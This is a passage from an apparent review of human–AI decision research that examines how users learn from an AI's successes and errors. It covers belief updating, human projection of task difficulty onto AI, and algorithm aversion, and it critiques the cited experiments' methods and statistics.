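Another problem with the assembly-line results is that Bansal and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring quarter of workers. This probably excluded some people who weren't trying, but it would also have excluded people who tried and failed to learn. If the 19 workers who remained all chose the best action by the end, and the six who were removed did so half the time, the average for all 25 was 88% rather than 100%. If Li and Steyvers had used the same filter, it could have removed every non-learner from the first three versions of their experiment and more than half of those in the reversed one.

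### Photographs, blood vessels and a Mars landing

*It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) studied a real AI system whose failures nobody had designed. The system answered questions about photographs and got about 62% of them right. Participants saw a photograph and a question, and predicted whether the system would answer correctly without seeing its answer. People with no experience of the system expected it to answer 75% of the questions correctly. They were often optimistic about counting questions, although such systems counted badly.

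In the main experiment, each participant worked with a single question, such as "What room is this?", and 100 photographs. Some participants found out after each of the first 50 whether the system had been right, and the others got no feedback. Nobody got feedback on the last 50, for which participants who had received feedback earlier correctly predicted whether the system would be right about 76% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Always predicting success would have been correct 58% of the time.

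This is good evidence that people learned from the outcomes, since the comparison group saw just as many photographs and the test used new ones. Participants also never saw the system's answer, so they could not check it themselves. But the result comes from only 14 people with feedback and 14 without, with two from each group on each of the seven questions. Those with feedback may also have learned something that applied only to their own question.

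Chandrasekaran and colleagues asked other participants to predict the system's exact answer, and feedback raised their accuracy from 21% to 51%. People learned, for example, that the system tended to answer "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the photograph showed. In another condition, participants practised on sets of photographs to which the system had given the same answer. They predicted 69% of the answers correctly during practice, compared with 49% for people who practised on single photographs. When both groups were tested on single photographs, however, those who had practised on sets scored 42% and the others scored 51%. A learning curve that covers only practice can therefore overstate what people have learned.

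Showing people the system's confidence as well as the outcomes did not significantly improve their predictions. This may be because the confidence contained little information. A simple cut-off on it correctly predicted success or failure only 60% of the time, compared with 97% for the best cut-off in Li and Steyvers' experiment.

In the blood-vessel experiment in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, the assistant's errors had a much simpler pattern, and most participants missed it. The 58 volunteers already knew the task. They judged 40 videos with the assistant's advice, seeing the correct answer after each, and then another 40 without feedback. The assistant gave wrong advice on ten videos in each set. In two of the three versions, nine of the ten errors involved the same kind of vessel, either stalled or flowing. In the third version, the errors were evenly split.

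Ten errors split nine to one are strong evidence of a pattern. An ideal learner who began by considering an even split and a nine-to-one split equally likely would favour the uneven split by 40 to 1 after seeing them. Yet only nine of the 33 people who used an uneven assistant and answered the question named the right kind of vessel. Most of them (64%) thought the errors were equal, as did 63% of the people whose assistant did make equal numbers of errors, so people's answers hardly depended on which assistant they had used.

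The researchers asked this question after the 40 videos without feedback, so some people may have forgotten what they had noticed earlier. Knowing the pattern would also have helped many of them very little. The assistant that made most of its errors on flowing vessels was wrong about 9 of the 28 videos it labelled "stalled", so those labels were still right 68% of the time. The largest group of participants was also right 68% of the time without help, so they had little to gain from overriding those labels.

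Participants' own ability to read the vessels may explain why their decisions seem to show more learning than their answers did. They rejected 68% of the wrong advice from the assistant that mislabelled flowing vessels, but only 48% from the one that missed stalls. Before they had any help from the assistant, they already recognised 75% of flowing vessels and only 57% of stalled ones. They could therefore often see that a vessel was flowing without knowing that the assistant tended to mislabel such vessels.

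Skill at the task made an even larger difference. The nine best participants, who were 88% accurate on their own, rejected 80% of the wrong advice and 9% of the correct advice. The 16 weakest, who were 51% accurate on their own, rejected 36% of the wrong advice and 23% of the correct advice. These weaker participants scored 67% with the assistant's help and would have scored 75% by accepting every recommendation. Both groups had received the same amount of feedback, so it would be a mistake to attribute the difference to how well they learned about the assistant.

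The same problem affects a more encouraging experiment. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022) had 132 people sort 256 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bears and bicycles. Participants had an AI's advice on 192 of the photographs and saw the correct answer after every one. Each person worked with one of three AIs, one less accurate than people, one about as accurate, and one more accurate.

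People did better with advice than without it in all three groups, including the one whose AI was less accurate than they were. Their accuracy was close to what they would have achieved by choosing the right answer whenever either they or the AI had it. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that the feedback helped people build a good mental model of the AI. They also point out that people are experts at recognising everyday objects, and that rating their confidence each time made participants think about how sure they were. The experiment had no group without feedback, and the results are averages over the whole session, so it's unclear how much the feedback contributed. Participants may have had little left to learn, because from the first trial they could compare the AI's suggestion with the photograph, and a darker colour showed when the AI was more confident.

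In Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, participants played mission commanders deciding whether to land a probe on Mars. In one phase, 90 people worked with an AI that was right on 60% of missions and failed in specific weather conditions. Some participants saw information about the weather, the satellites and the probe's angle of entry. Others saw only charts of the planned trajectory, so they could not have identified the weather conditions in which the AI failed, however many outcomes they saw.

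People who had the extra information followed less of the AI's wrong advice, and those who also answered questions about that information followed only about 40%. But the information also helped them judge whether a landing was safe, so they could have rejected bad advice without learning when the AI tended to fail. Srivastava and colleagues do not mention telling participants whether the AI had been right, and they report averages over ten missions, about four of which involved an error. Their experiment is better evidence that users need to see the relevant features than that users learn from outcomes.

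Users who work out a failure rule can sometimes prevent the failures. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a strategy game in which researchers made AI players fail in particular situations. One AI stopped attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this could position their units to draw enemies out of that quarter, and the AI would keep fighting. They also made better choices about when to use the AI. Some of their advantage may come from general skill at the game, since good players are probably also better at working out such rules.

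None of these more natural experiments shows how people's knowledge of a failure region grew from trial to trial. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a paper in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, points out that few studies directly compare different patterns of failure. The best learning curves therefore still come from the two artificial tasks, where the only useful cues were a few visible features or a single number.

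Those tasks also supplied errors much faster than a useful AI normally would. Li and Steyvers' participants saw about 25 failures in a session that typically lasted nine minutes. An AI that is right 95% of the time would take 500 cases to fail that often, which is ten weeks of work for a professional who handles ten cases per working day. She would have to remember the early failures for most of that time, and Li and Steyvers note that they could not tell from a single session how well people retain what they have learned.

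## How far one outcome changes a user's expectations

A user's learning curve is made up of many small changes in her expectations. Each outcome may change how often she expects the AI to be right about that kind of case, and about other kinds too. If her expectations change too little, she keeps relying on the AI in cases where it fails, even after the outcomes have given her reason to stop. If each outcome changes her expectations about too many other kinds of case, she ends up expecting the AI to be equally reliable on all of them and can't tell which recommendations to check.

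### Surprise and the learning rate

Like Li and Steyvers' model, many models of learning assume that people react to surprise, the gap between an outcome and what they expected. In its simplest form, the rule is:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (outcome − old expectation)

The outcome counts as 100% if the AI was right and 0% if it was wrong. With a learning rate of 0.1, a user who expects 90% accuracy drops to 81% after a failure and rises to 91% after a success. A user who expects 30% drops to 27% after a failure and rises to 37% after a success. So a sharp drop in expectations after a trusted AI fails is not necessarily an overreaction. A user who has already learned where the AI fails should lower her expectations only slightly when it fails there again.

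*Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025) describes an online experiment in which people tried to detect deepfakes with an AI's advice. They did equally well whether they saw the advice while deciding or after making a first judgement. A computational model of their choices indicated that their trust in the AI changed over time, based on what they expected of its ability, and affected how willing they were to agree with it. This finding doesn't show whether they knew which fakes the AI missed.

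The same rule can track separate expectations for different kinds of cases. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), people saw a "like" or "dislike" cue, heard some music and rated it. The researchers' model gives each cue its own expected rating, and an outcome changes only the expectation for the cue that came before it. The model's learning rate also depends on how large the surprises are.

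A user with a fixed learning rate can react too little to early outcomes and too much to later ones. An ideal learner reacts less to each new outcome, because it is a smaller share of everything she has seen. If her starting belief counts as much as ten imagined cases (S = 10), her learning rate is 9% for the first outcome, 5% for the tenth and 0.9% for the hundredth. A user with a fixed rate of 4.5% therefore reacts half as much as she should to the first outcome, about the right amount to the twelfth, and five times too much to the hundredth.

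*Adjust for Trust* (2025) includes a fixed-rate rule among its methods for estimating a user's trust from the AI's record. At a rate of 20%, an outcome from five interactions ago counts only a third as much as the latest one. A user who learned this way would soon notice if an update made the AI worse, but her estimate would keep fluctuating even if the AI's accuracy never changed.

### Half the prescribed change

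In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, 240 people worked with the same AI on three tasks: spotting grammar errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. Each person did ten trials of each task. The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that it was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures, and they varied the order of the tasks.

Participants' beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under the Beta–Bernoulli model. Psychologists call this conservative updating, and Ward Edwards described it in the 1960s. Biswas and colleagues measured it with the slope of a line relating the reported changes in belief to the correct changes under the model, so a slope of 1 would mean that people updated fully. The estimates ranged from 0.47 to 0.52, depending on how strictly the researchers screened the answers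 they used to estimate S.

Suppose a participant expects the AI to get 70% of the grammar questions right, with S = 10. The AI then gets three of ten questions right. An ideal learner would now expect 50%, but if she moves only half as far, she will expect 60%. If she would get 55% right on her own, she should now answer the questions herself, but she will keep handing them to the AI.

However, the benchmark depends partly on participants' own forecasts, because S is calculated from what they said they would believe after a correct answer and after an incorrect one. A slope of 0.5 therefore means, roughly, that people moved half as far as their forecasts implied. Answering the two hypothetical questions together may have led them to exaggerate the difference. Someone who answered 80% and 60%, for example, would have an S of only 4, and under the model every outcome should then change her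 expectations a lot. Some of the apparent conservatism may come from such exaggerated forecasts.

Ten trials per task are also too few to show where beliefs would settle. Two ways of updating would both leave the participant in the example expecting about 60% after ten outcomes. If she always stayed halfway between her starting belief and the ideal learner's, she would never go below 50%, however many failures she saw. With a fixed learning rate of 3%, she would eventually get close to the true 30%.

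*Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* found that advice raised participants' accuracy from 42% to 51% on average, less than it would have for an ideal Bayesian decision-maker. Participants had to work out how good their advisers were from outcomes alone. They may have learned too slowly about the advisers or given their own answers too much weight.

### Belief reports that did not move

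As the August 2026 reanalysis by Biswas and colleagues showed, the average slope of about 0.5 includes the 67.3% of belief reports that did not move at all. Participants changed another 9% by less than five percentage points. The slope rises as more of the unchanged reports are left out:

| Reports included | Slope | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All reports in the analysis | 0.494 | 0.405–0.586 |
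| Without the runs of ten best described as "no updating" | 0.682 | 0.590–0.792 |
| Only runs with at least two changes | 0.719 | 0.617–0.835 |
| Only reports that changed | 0.949 | 0.831–1.081 |

The last row excludes some reports based on how people responded, which can raise the slope even if nobody updates well. The row therefore doesn't establish that people update almost perfectly whenever they update at all.

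Suppose two successes in a row each justify a rise of 4 points. One user ignores the first success and raises her belief by 4 points after the second. Another raises her belief by 2 points each time, but doesn't bother to move the slider until the total reaches 4. Both report changes of 0 and then 4, so both have a slope of 0.5 overall and 1 among the reports that moved. The second user raised her belief by only half the amount each outcome justified, but the last row of the table would make her look ideal.

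An average slope near 1 could also occur if some people changed their expectations much too far and others too little. Biswas and colleagues therefore treat the 0.949 as a description of the reports that changed, not as an estimate of how people learn.

The sizes of the changes suggest that some participants saved up changes in their expectations before reporting them. When participants changed their reports, the change was about 19 points higher after a success than after a failure, with other factors held constant. For an ideal learner with S = 10, the difference would be 9 points for the first outcome and 5 for the tenth. This comparison is rough because S varied between participants. Participants who overreacted to outcomes could also have produced the same pattern.

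Participants were more likely to change their reported beliefs when the outcome was further from what they believed. They also changed them slightly more often in the first three trials of a task (about 37% of the time) than later (29% to 33%). AI literacy, enjoyment of thinking and general trust in automation did not clearly predict whose reported beliefs stayed the same throughout a task.

Some participants never moved the slider in any of their 30 trials, and their beliefs were off by 29.5 points on average throughout. The others started about equally far off, at 30.5 points, but reduced their error to 21.1 points by the end of a task. Those who never moved the slider saw outcomes just as far from their stated beliefs as the others did. They may have learned something without reporting it. A model that combined their reports with their decisions to use the AI might show this, but the reanalysis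 does not include one.

### The same record from an AI, a person or a die

How far people's expectations move also depends on what they think produced the outcomes. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, ran a preregistered experiment with 900 people. Each participant saw 24 sequences of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure, and decided after each sequence whether to count on the next outcome being a success. Everyone saw the same sequences, but some were told that they came from an AI predicting stock prices, others from a person doing so, and others from dice rolls. A dice roll counted as a success if it beat an unknown threshold that stayed the same throughout a sequence.

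Herold and colleagues compared each mostly successful sequence with a version in which the successes and failures were swapped. They excluded the fastest and slowest 5% of participants, which left 810. People counted on success more often after the mostly successful version, by 61 percentage points for the human, 56 for the AI and 30 for the dice.

The difference between the AI and the dice is clear, but the difference between the AI and the human is less certain. A simple comparison of participants found no significant difference between the AI and the human, but a regression on all their decisions did. The regression accounts for some people being more optimistic than others, but not for some reacting more strongly to success. It may therefore treat one person's 24 decisions as more independent than they are, which would overstate the certainty of the difference.

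Participants reacted too weakly to the dice rolls. If all six thresholds were equally likely, five successes in eight rolls would make the next success about 60% likely, and three would make it 40% likely. Participants should have counted on success after every mostly successful sequence and after none of the others, a difference of 100 percentage points. They apparently treated the rolls as pure chance, although past rolls gave information about the unknown threshold. Similarly, a user who dismisses an AI's errors as bad luck could miss an area where the AI tends to fail.

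The order of the outcomes also mattered for the dice. When the successes came late in a sequence, people were about 14 percentage points less likely to count on another success, as if the dice were due to fail. For the AI and the human, order made almost no difference, which is the correct response if their accuracy is constant.

These results show how people respond to a short record, not how they learn about one AI over time, because each sequence could come from a different AI. Participants also gave only yes-or-no answers, so a rise in expectation from 49% to 51% looks the same as a rise from 10% to 90%.

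### From one task to the next

Participants in Biswas and colleagues' study partly carried their beliefs over from one task to the next. If a participant's belief was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their starting belief in the next was 3.0 points higher in the main analysis and 4.3 points higher in a simpler one.

Part of this link could come from personality. People who generally trusted automation more also had higher starting beliefs, by 8.4 points for each point on a five-point trust scale. They would tend to report high beliefs on every task, even if nothing carried over from one task to the next. The main analysis allows for differences between people, but each person moved to a new task only twice, so it can't separate personality from carryover very well.

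The AI's actual accuracy is better evidence that beliefs carry over between tasks, because the researchers set it themselves and randomized the task order. Its accuracy in one task predicted people's starting beliefs in the next, but added nothing to the prediction once the analysis included their earlier beliefs. This result is expected if the AI's performance changed people's beliefs and they carried those beliefs into the next task.

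The effect on decisions was probably small. A belief 10 points higher was associated with about 17% to 20% higher odds of using the AI, so 3 points would raise the odds by only about 5%. The carried-over difference should also shrink as people see outcomes on the new task. For an ideal learner with S = 10, a 3-point difference would fall to 1.5 points after ten outcomes.

Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, found larger effects on reliance. The 611 participants predicted how much water two fictional crops needed, based on sunshine, temperature and wind. A useful hint made one crop easy to predict, while the other was hard. Participants first studied 20 examples showing the AI's errors, then practised on ten more with feedback. For each of ten new predictions per crop, they then chose whether to use their own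 or the AI's.

In some groups the AI made the best possible predictions for both crops. In others it did so for only one and made additional errors on the other. The researchers also varied the amount of unpredictable noise in the crops' water needs. The table shows how often people used the AI for the crop it predicted as well as possible.

| Crop the AI predicted as well as possible | Random noise | AI also good at the other crop | AI bad at the other crop |
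|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Small, every time | 46% | 35% |
| Easy | Large, occasional | 52% | 41% |
| Hard | Small, every time | 78% | 73% (not significant) |
| Hard | Large, occasional | 71% | 82% |

The AI's errors on the hard crop reduced participants' reliance on it for the easy crop by 11 percentage points, with either kind of noise. This hurt their accuracy, because their own predictions were off by 8 or 9 units on average and the AI's by about 3. They had also seen 30 outcomes for the easy crop, so they had little reason to judge the AI there by its performance on the hard one.

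When noise was occasional, the AI's errors on the hard crop did not significantly change people's estimates of its accuracy on the easy crop, but people still used it less. Seeing the AI fail may have made them wary of it in general, even though they knew it was good at the easy crop. If so, correcting their estimates of its accuracy would not have restored their reliance on it.

In the last row, the AI's errors on the easy crop made people rely on it more for the hard one, which Erlei and colleagues did not expect. Perhaps the AI's good predictions stood out more next to its bad ones. The effect appeared with only one kind of noise, so it needs replication.

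Erlei and colleagues point out that the two tasks were also very similar. Some participants may have been judging how well the AI predicts water needs in general, and would perhaps have been less likely to expect errors in an unrelated task after seeing it make them in this one.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied a much wider range of tasks. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. For most pairs of questions chosen at random, they did not revise it. The researchers therefore trained a program to find pairs that would change people's minds, and collected 18,972 responses on questions from 79 tasks. The program could partly predict which pairs would do so, which suggests that people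 have similar ideas about which tasks go together. (Those ideas may reflect what is hard for people, which need not be hard for an AI.)

Vafa and colleagues' participants may only appear to have separated tasks better than Biswas and colleagues' did, because they saw just one answer before revising each estimate, compared with ten outcomes per task in Biswas and colleagues' experiment. In the latter, two thirds of belief reports did not change even after an outcome on the same task, so an unchanged estimate for a different question is weak evidence that the answer had no effect on expectations beyond its own task.

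### When a belief should spread

Biswas and colleagues assume that a rational user would start each new task afresh, but this is only right if an AI's accuracy on one task provides no information about its accuracy on another. If some AIs are better than others at most things, a good record on grammar is a reason to expect more of the same AI on travel. An ideal learner would use a rule like this:

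expected accuracy on new task = typical accuracy + *r* × (belief about old task − typical accuracy)

Here *r* is the correlation between accuracy on the two tasks across the AIs she might be using, assuming that accuracy varies equally on both. If *r* is 0.3, she should expect 3 points more accuracy on the new task for every 10 points more she expects on the old one. That matches the main estimate from the experiment. The participants' adjustment of 3 to 4 points was therefore too large only if they should have expected a weaker correlation, and the experiment gave them no information about how strong it was.

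People seem to use similar rules when they learn about each other. *How the self-concept structures social role learning* tests a model in which a surprise about one trait changes expectations about others in proportion to how strongly the traits are correlated. If someone turns out to be 30 points more sociable than expected and the correlation between "sociable" and "friendly" is 0.5, the surprise counts as 15 points for "friendly". The learning rate determines how many of those 15 points the observer adds to her expectation of friendliness.

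When an AI makes an error, users should change their expectations for other cases where the same cause could lead to errors. Suppose the readmission classifier does badly with heart patients because it can't see their latest test results. The doctor should then also expect problems with kidney patients whose condition changes quickly, even if she has never seen the classifier fail for one. But she has no reason to doubt it for patients whose old results are still accurate, so she shouldn't lower her opinion of it equally for everyone.

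How much a user loses by holding one opinion of the AI across all tasks depends on her own ability. With the accuracies that Biswas and colleagues set, a user who pooled the three tasks would expect the AI to be right 60% of the time on each. If she would be right 50% of the time on her own, she would use the AI for everything and get 60% of the answers right, but she could get 67% by doing the grammar herself. If she would be right 70% of the time on her own, she would never use the AI, though she could get 77% by using it only for questions about pictures.

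Users can be misled even when they generalize only between similar tasks. Vafa and colleagues imagine an AI that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees it succeed at the first two may reasonably conclude that it can do all three. If she then gives it equal numbers of each kind of question, it will answer only two thirds of them correctly. With an AI that could do only arithmetic, she might ask only arithmetic questions and get correct answers to all of them. The more capable AI would then give her worse results because its abilities are harder to guess.

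Checking a few answers on the new task can reveal the largest differences in accuracy. If the AI is right 30% of the time on that task, three answers will include at least one error 97% of the time, compared with 27% if it is right 90% of the time.

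## Why a few striking errors mislead users

Some errors affect users' judgment of an AI more than they should as evidence. An error can be striking because a person would easily have avoided it, the answer looks absurd, the consequences were serious, or the AI had not yet built up a good record. These features don't necessarily show how often the AI will fail again, or on which cases.

A costly error is a good reason to demand more certainty before accepting an AI's advice, but it is no better evidence than a cheap error that the AI is often wrong. In the assembly-line game, the 16-cent penalty for accepting wrong advice meant that players needed to be more than 80% sure Marvin was right before accepting its advice. With a 32-cent penalty, that threshold would have been 89%.

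Absurd errors also make up a disproportionate share of the errors a user knows about, because she can spot them without seeing whether the AI turned out to be right. Suppose an AI is wrong on 4% of easy cases and 20% of hard ones, and a user sees equal numbers of both. If she notices every error on the easy cases but only one in ten on the hard ones, she will know of twice as many errors on easy cases as on hard ones.

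A striking error can lower a user's trust in the AI on every kind of case, or it can give her a wrong idea of where the AI fails. Take the doctor whose classifier is wrong for 30% of type A patients and 5% of type B patients, and suppose that a striking error happens to involve type B. (Even with perfect records, she has about a 13% chance of seeing errors only in type B among her first 20 patients.) If she would be right about 80% of type A patients and 85% of type B patients on her own, her choices have these results:

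| What the doctor does | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Decides type A herself and accepts advice on type B (best) | 92% |
| Accepts all advice | 90% |
| Decides everything herself | 84% |
| Decides type B herself and accepts advice on type A | 82% |

In this example, distrusting the classifier in general leaves her 8 percentage points below the best policy, and distrusting it in the wrong place leaves her 10 points below. Most experiments on striking errors measure only general trust or overall use, so they can't show whether people were also wrong about where the AI fails.

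### Failing an easy task as a sign of low ability

When a person fails an easy task, other people usually conclude that he isn't very able. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that users judge AI the same way because of human projection, the assumption that tasks that are hard or easy for people are also hard or easy for AI.

The theory starts from an ability model, which gives each person or AI a single number for ability and each task a number for difficulty. Success becomes more likely as ability rises and less likely as difficulty rises. Examiners use similar models, from item response theory, to score school tests.

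In such a model, failures on easy tasks and successes on hard ones are the most informative about ability. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong AI gets 98% of easy tasks and 70% of hard tasks right, while a weak one gets 80% and 20%. A failure on an easy task lowers the probability that the AI is strong from 50% to 9%, but a failure on a hard task lowers it only to 27%. A success on a hard task raises it to 78%, but a success on an easy task raises it only to 55%.

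To reason this way about an AI, a user needs to know which tasks are hard for it. Dreyfuss and Raux assume that she mixes what is true of the AI with what is true of people:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for the AI

Here λ is the degree of projection, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. Dreyfuss and Raux derive this formula by assuming that a user has some unreliable information about what is hard for the AI and fills the gaps with what she knows about people. The less reliable her information, the higher λ is.

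They tested the theory with 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international school test. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong in an online test, and gave the same problems to GPT-3.5, the 2023 version of ChatGPT. It answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people, and failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty. The results imply a correlation of about −0.05 between human difficulty and the AI's success. The true correlation probably lies between −0.14 and 0.05, so human difficulty was almost useless for predicting where this AI would fail. Much better models have since replaced GPT-3.5, but because its failure rate barely varied with human difficulty, it is easy to see how much people's beliefs depended on that difficulty.

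Participants expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest. Before seeing any outcomes, they therefore trusted it too much on easy problems and too little on hard ones. A separate group who predicted other people's answers expected a much steeper decline, from 85% to 30%. But the most optimistic tenth of that group expected a decline about as gentle as the one expected for ChatGPT. Participants may therefore have based their predictions almost fully on how hard the problems are for people, and simply thought ChatGPT was better at maths.

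*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) also found high expectations. In its trivia experiment, people who received no feedback thought an AI would get 3.0 more questions out of 12 right than they had, and that another person would get 0.8 more. Participants also expected the AI's performance to vary less between types of problem. A user who expects an AI to be about equally good at everything has little reason to look for a failure region until she sees a surprising error.

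Dreyfuss and Raux next tested how seeing one outcome changes people's expectations. About 800 people estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving a hard problem, saw whether it had solved a different problem, and revised their estimate. As the ability model predicts, they lowered their estimates more after it failed an easy problem than a hard one, and raised them more after it solved a hard problem than an easy one.

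A failure on an easy problem lowered people's expectations by only about 5 percentage points more than a failure on a hard one. Each extra point of human difficulty made the drop 0.076 percentage points smaller, and the easy problems that ChatGPT failed had an average difficulty of 9%, compared with 77% for the hard ones. A success on a hard problem raised expectations by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one. In this experiment, people overweighted impressive successes even more than embarrassing failures.

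### Whether easy-task errors reduce use

A 5-point shift in expectations may be too small to change what people do. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written prompts. One, three or five of the attempts failed, and the failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, which earned them 50 cents for each success. The rules made it best to bid exactly what they thought using the tool was worth.

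People who had seen more errors bid less, averaging 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. If participants were indifferent to risk, those bids imply they expected to succeed 54%, 48% and 42% of the time, although the tool had succeeded in 90%, 70% and 50% of the examples. They had to write their own prompts, so some of their caution may reflect doubts about their own prompting.

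The difficulty of the failed diagrams did not significantly affect people's bids. They bid about 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 after errors on complex ones, a gap of a little over a cent before rounding. This doesn't contradict Dreyfuss and Raux, because the experiment wasn't precise enough to rule out a gap of 2.5 cents, which is what a 5-point drop in the expected chance of success would be worth. Participants' ratings of how useful AI would be to them fell slightly more after errors on simple diagrams than after errors on complex ones. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never followed AI-related content bid less after five errors on simple diagrams than after five on complex ones.

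The average bid is also a poor measure of whether participants learned where the tool failed. Someone who saw the tool fail on simple diagrams should bid less for new simple diagrams and more for complex ones. The new diagrams included both, so these changes could cancel out, leaving the same average whether participants had learned the pattern perfectly or missed it completely.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that users react both to whether an AI's errors follow the pattern they expected and to how clearly they can see that pattern. A calculator's abilities are nothing like a person's, but its users know exactly what it can do. Users could probably notice errors on the simplest diagrams as easily as errors on the most complex ones. Anthis and colleagues expect that errors tied to something obscure, such as unusual characters in the labels, would put users off more than errors on simple diagrams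 do. But an unexpected pattern can be hard to learn. Many of Li and Steyvers' participants never learned the reversed confidence rule, although every trial showed the AI's confidence.

### Using the AI for everything or nothing

Projection can do more harm when a user has to decide which tasks to give to an AI. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, people solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, and the AI solved 66% of each. With equal numbers of both, using the AI only for the hard problems works best and gives 72% correct answers, compared with 66% when it is used for everything and 51% when it isn't used at all.

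If a user projects completely and already knows how well people do, she explains everything she sees the AI do with a single ability score. The table shows what she would conclude after many outcomes if success followed a logistic curve, the usual choice in item response theory.

| Problems she gives the AI | Accuracy she infers on easy problems | Accuracy she infers on hard problems | Her next choice |
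|---|---|---|---|
| Hard only | 96% | 66% | AI for everything |
| Easy only | 66% | 14% | People for everything |
| Equal numbers of both | 90% | 42% | AI for everything |

If she begins with hard problems, she sees the AI do much better than people. In her model, this means it has more ability than people, so it must also beat them on easy problems. If she begins with easy problems, she sees it do worse than people and concludes that it must be worse at hard ones too. Even after seeing both, she looks for the single ability score that best fits all the outcomes. The AI's large advantage on hard problems then outweighs its smaller disadvantage on easy ones, so she keeps using it for both.

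Dreyfuss and Raux prove a general version of this result. A choice is stable if it still seems best to the user once she holds the beliefs that, within her model, best explain the outcomes it produces. With complete projection, using the AI for only one type of task is never stable, but not using it at all is always stable because she then sees no outcomes that could change her mind. The proof assumes that λ stays fixed, so it doesn't apply to a user who notices that the AI keeps failing easy problems and stops projecting.

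In the experiment, participants made 60 decisions, half about easy problems and half about hard ones. Each time they chose the AI or a randomly selected person, then saw whether the one they chose had solved the problem. Finally, they decided who would solve ten more problems of each type. For some participants the AI was "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and typed out its example answers. For others it was a "black box", which Dreyfuss and Raux described without any reference to humans.

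With Morgan, 34% of participants ended up choosing to use the AI for everything, compared with 15% with the black box. The share who made the best choice, using the AI only for hard problems, rose from 55% with Morgan to 73% with the black box. This increase accounts for almost the whole decrease in using the AI for everything, which suggests that participants with the black box had a better idea of where the AI failed. If they had merely become more suspicious, more of them should have stopped using the AI altogether.

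These figures come from only 117 people. In an earlier sample of 309, the black box also reduced the share who used the AI for everything, but it didn't increase the share who made the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants had misjudged which problems were hard for people, so they told the second sample that the easy problems were at "grade school" level and the hard ones at "high school" level.

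Even with Morgan, just over half of the participants made a choice that complete projection rules out. These participants either never projected completely or learned from the outcomes that the AI was better only at the hard problems.

### Useless answers that look unreasonable

Dreyfuss and Raux also studied a real chatbot called Dewey, which answers questions about pregnancy and parenting. Dewey compares each question with a list of prepared questions and shows the answer to the closest match. People have checked all the answers, so when Dewey fails, it usually gives good advice on the wrong subject.

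Some of these failures look more sensible than others. When a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, the AI may give advice on whether to install it in the front or the back. Or it may give advice on brands of baby food. Neither answer is useful, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

The 905 participants had children, were expecting a child or were trying to have one. Each read five real conversations with Dewey, three with useful answers followed by two with useless ones. Other parents had rated the useless answers beforehand, and Dreyfuss and Raux used those ratings to show one group failures that looked reasonable and the other group failures that were equally useless but looked unreasonable.

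Unreasonable failures reduced participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than reasonable ones did, and their trust by 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of people who had seen unreasonable failures chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Within three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (about six people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) had asked Dewey a question. Because so few people did, the effect on later use is much less well established than the effect on trust.

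Participants rated Dewey's accuracy on parenting questions in general. An unreasonable answer may also have made them expect errors on particular topics, such as car seats, but the experiment didn't measure that.

### Algorithm aversion

The idea that people abandon algorithms after seeing them make mistakes comes largely from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In five studies, participants predicted either how well business students would do or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's, usually their own. Before choosing, they had seen how accurate the model's forecasts were, how accurate the person's were, both, or neither.

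The model was more accurate in every study. People's average error was 15% to 29% larger than the model's for the students and 90% to 97% larger for the states. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Even those who had seen both sets of forecasts were less likely to choose it, although 83% of them had seen the model do better than the person.

In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no forecasts, and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Participants' confidence in their own forecasts hardly changed after they saw how those forecasts turned out. The model's predictions for the students were off by about 23 percentile points on average, so lower confidence in it may have been reasonable. But it was a mistake to choose a person whose predictions were even further off. When participants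 were equally confident in the model and the person, most chose the person.

These experiments show a drop in general trust. Participants had to use one source for all their paid forecasts, so even someone who had learned exactly where the model failed couldn't use it for some students and their own judgement for others.

Dietvorst and colleagues also tested only a single choice after a series of outcomes. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, followed 87 people through ten flood forecasts. In each round, participants predicted a river's water level, saw advice, revised their prediction and learned the actual level. Everyone saw the same advice, which was badly wrong in the first round and good in the other nine. Some people thought it came from an algorithm, and others thought it came from a human expert.

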